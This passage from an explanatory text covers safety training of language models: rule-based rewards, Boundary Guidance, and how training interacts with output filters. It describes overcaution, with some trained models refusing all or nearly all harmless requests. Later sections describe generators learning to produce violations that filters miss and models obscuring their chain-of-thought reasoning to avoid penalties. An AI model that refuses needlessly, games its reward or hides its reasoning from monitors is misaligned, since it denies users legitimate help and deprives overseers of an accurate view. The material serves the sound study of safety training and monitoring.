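Fine-tuning on accepted samples ignores the rejected ones, whereas reinforcement learning uses both. In one common version, the generator writes several replies to a prompt and a reward function scores them. If four replies score 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1, the algorithm makes the first two more likely and the last two less likely. The process then repeats with the updated generator.

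A rule check can supply the reward directly, with one point for a pass and none for a failure, but few safety norms are that simple. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI turned a longer policy into a score. OpenAI divided the policy into propositions, which are true-or-false statements about a reply, such as that it apologises, criticises the user or provides some of what the user asked for. A fixed language model, the grader, estimates the probability that each proposition is true. Rules then specify which combinations of propositions are best for each type of request. A request for criminal advice should get a short apology and a refusal without a lecture, while a harmless request should get a full answer.

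The reward for a reply is

helpfulness score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ,

where each φ is one of the grader's probabilities, or a combination of them, and each w is a weight. The helpfulness score comes from a reward model trained only on harmless requests. To find the weights, the team took pairs of replies in which the rules prefer one to the other, and minimised the average of

max(0, 1 + reward of the worse reply − reward of the better reply).

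This penalty is zero once the better reply leads by at least one point. Suppose a harmful answer has a helpfulness score of 2 and a polite refusal has a score of 1. Without the rules, the penalty is 2. If the rules subtract three points for providing forbidden content and add one for refusing properly, the rewards become −1 and 2, and the penalty falls to zero. Because the method adds its terms, one proposition with a large enough weight can decide the outcome. The geometric mean in Sparrow prevented this. The weight is finite, though, so a very high helpfulness score could outweigh it.

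People labelled only 518 replies, which the researchers used to improve the grader's instructions by hand. They set the weights using comparisons between replies written by a model for this purpose, with one ideal reply and three flawed ones for each of about 6,700 prompts. Around 300 prompts for each type of request would have been enough, because there are so few weights to set.

The largest grader, comparable in size to GPT-4, agreed with the human labels on 93.6% of judgements, and the next largest on 74.8%. These figures are probably a little high, because the labelled replies were also used to refine the instructions. Generators trained with smaller graders refused more harmless requests, so a grader's false alarms can carry over to the generator.

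Researchers on the team then judged replies to 353 prompts without knowing which model had written them. They compared three models: one trained with helpfulness data alone, one with added safety ratings from people, and one with the rule-based reward.

| Training | Replies without forbidden content | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Human safety ratings added | 100% | 84.7% |
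| Rule-based reward added | 97.3% | 97.0% |

Mu and colleagues combine the two columns into an F1 score that weights them equally, and the model trained with the rule-based reward scores highest, at 97.1%. The helpfulness-only model scores 95.8%, above the 91.7% of the model trained on human safety ratings, even though it produced forbidden content in 6.4% of its replies. An operator who considers one such reply far worse than one needless refusal would rank those two models in the opposite order.

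The comparison also depends on the quality of the human ratings. The first model trained on them refused every harmless request in the test, because the annotators had seen too few needless refusals to mark down. The researchers had to add examples of these before they could use the model as a baseline. Mistakes like this are quicker to fix in a set of rules. OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* reports that the company had used the method since the launch of GPT-4. It also warns that using a model to judge safety reduces human oversight and may amplify that model's biases.

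### Training for the filter that will be there

If the generator will run behind a filter, a developer might reward it simply for passing. Ball and Haupt (2026) argue in *Don't Walk the Line* that this pushes replies towards the borderline. With the bank's threshold of 0.30, a draft that scores 0.29 for violation gets the same reward as one that scores 0.04, so training that brings a generator's drafts down from 0.62 to 0.29 does not push them any lower. Near the threshold, a small error by the filter can release a violation or block a good answer.

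Their method, Boundary Guidance, rewards distance from the threshold on either side. If t is the filter's estimate that a reply is unsafe and the threshold is 0.5, the reward is

helpfulness score + |t − 0.5|.

A reply with t = 0.02 earns a bonus of 0.48, and one with t = 0.45 earns 0.05. A reply with t = 0.98 is almost certainly harmful, but it also earns 0.48 because the filter will block it. Ball and Haupt prove that a system with a well-placed threshold is least useful when t is at the threshold, provided that, as t rises, passing a reply never becomes more attractive and blocking it never becomes less attractive.

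They trained four open models with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters and had GPT-4.1 grade the outputs that passed the filter. Average harmfulness fell for all four, for instance from 0.19 to 0.04 for Qwen2.5-7B. Helpfulness rose significantly for two and did not change significantly for the others. Without the helpfulness term, the smallest model learned to refuse nearly everything. When ShieldGemma-2B, a weaker filter, replaced Llama Guard 2 in a version without the helpfulness term, harmfulness still fell, but helpfulness dropped from 2.99 to 2.10.

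Another experiment shows how much the method relies on the filter. For harmful prompts, Ball and Haupt rewarded only replies that looked more unsafe, expecting the filter to catch them. The generators refused less often and wrote more explicit answers, some of which the filter missed, and harmfulness rose for three of the four models. Even the standard reward does not discourage plainly harmful replies, so releasing such a model without its filter would be unwise.

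### When training hides the violations

A filter blocks a reply or it doesn't, but training only changes probabilities. As the work on GUARD showed, ordinary fine-tuning never reduces a violation's probability to zero. Lee, Park and colleagues give a limit on what can remain. If δ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the target distribution to the trained generator's, the share of drafts that the filter would still reject is at most

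1 − e^(−δ).

A divergence of 0.05 allows up to 4.9%, and fine-tuning may leave a much larger divergence. The smallest Qwen3 model was trained on refusals, more than 95% of which had passed the filter. Without the added instruction, it still gave harmful responses to 40.4% of the HarmBench requests, down from 68.4%.

Training can also make violations harder to find. On the prompt discussed earlier, the bank's filter blocks the 80% of drafts that name a fund but passes the 10% that only describe one, so half of the accepted drafts are violations. A generator that learned perfectly from these accepted drafts would describe a fund in half of its replies, up from a tenth, and the filter would accept every reply. The bank would no longer see the 80% rejection rate that had signaled a problem with this prompt.

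Reinforcement learning could go further and teach the generator to describe a fund almost every time, if the helpfulness score favours concrete advice and such a description therefore earns more than an acceptable reply. This is the same overoptimisation that affects best-of-n, but training makes it part of the generator. The reward does not distinguish acceptable replies from unacceptable ones that the filter misses, so training strengthens both.

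Penalising what a reasoning model writes in its chain of thought carries the same risk. If a developer deducts points whenever the reasoning mentions taking a shortcut, the model can avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by not mentioning them. Someone who monitored only the reasoning couldn't tell which had happened. Ball and Haupt cite a 2025 warning by Bowen Baker and colleagues that too much optimisation pressure can lead a model to obscure its reasoning.

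A developer who trains against one detector therefore needs another way to count violations. Human labels on a random sample of replies work, as long as nobody trains on them. A second classifier is cheaper than human labeling but may miss the same violations as the first detector.

### Why the filter usually stays

Training and filtering reduce risk at different points, so many systems use both. In the bank's first example, 5% of drafts were violations, and the filter left a residual violation rate of about 0.6%. If training cuts violations to 1% of drafts and the filter works as well as before, the residual rate falls to 0.11%, and the filter has fewer drafts to reject. Without the filter, 1% of the trained generator's responses would be violations, compared with about 0.6% for the untrained generator with the filter.

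The benefit disappears if training has mainly removed the violations that the filter could catch. If 1% of drafts contain violations and the filter misses 50% of them, the residual rate returns to about 0.6%. The bank would have to measure the miss rate again after training, because the old rate was measured on drafts that the generator no longer writes.

A separate filter is also easier to change. If the bank finds a new kind of violation, it can add a rule or lower a threshold the same day, whereas retraining the generator takes longer and may alter replies that were fine. The filter also records each block, which helps the bank notice when users or the generator start to behave differently. If anyone can download the model, however, the developer cannot make users keep the filter, and training may be the only protection that stays with the model.
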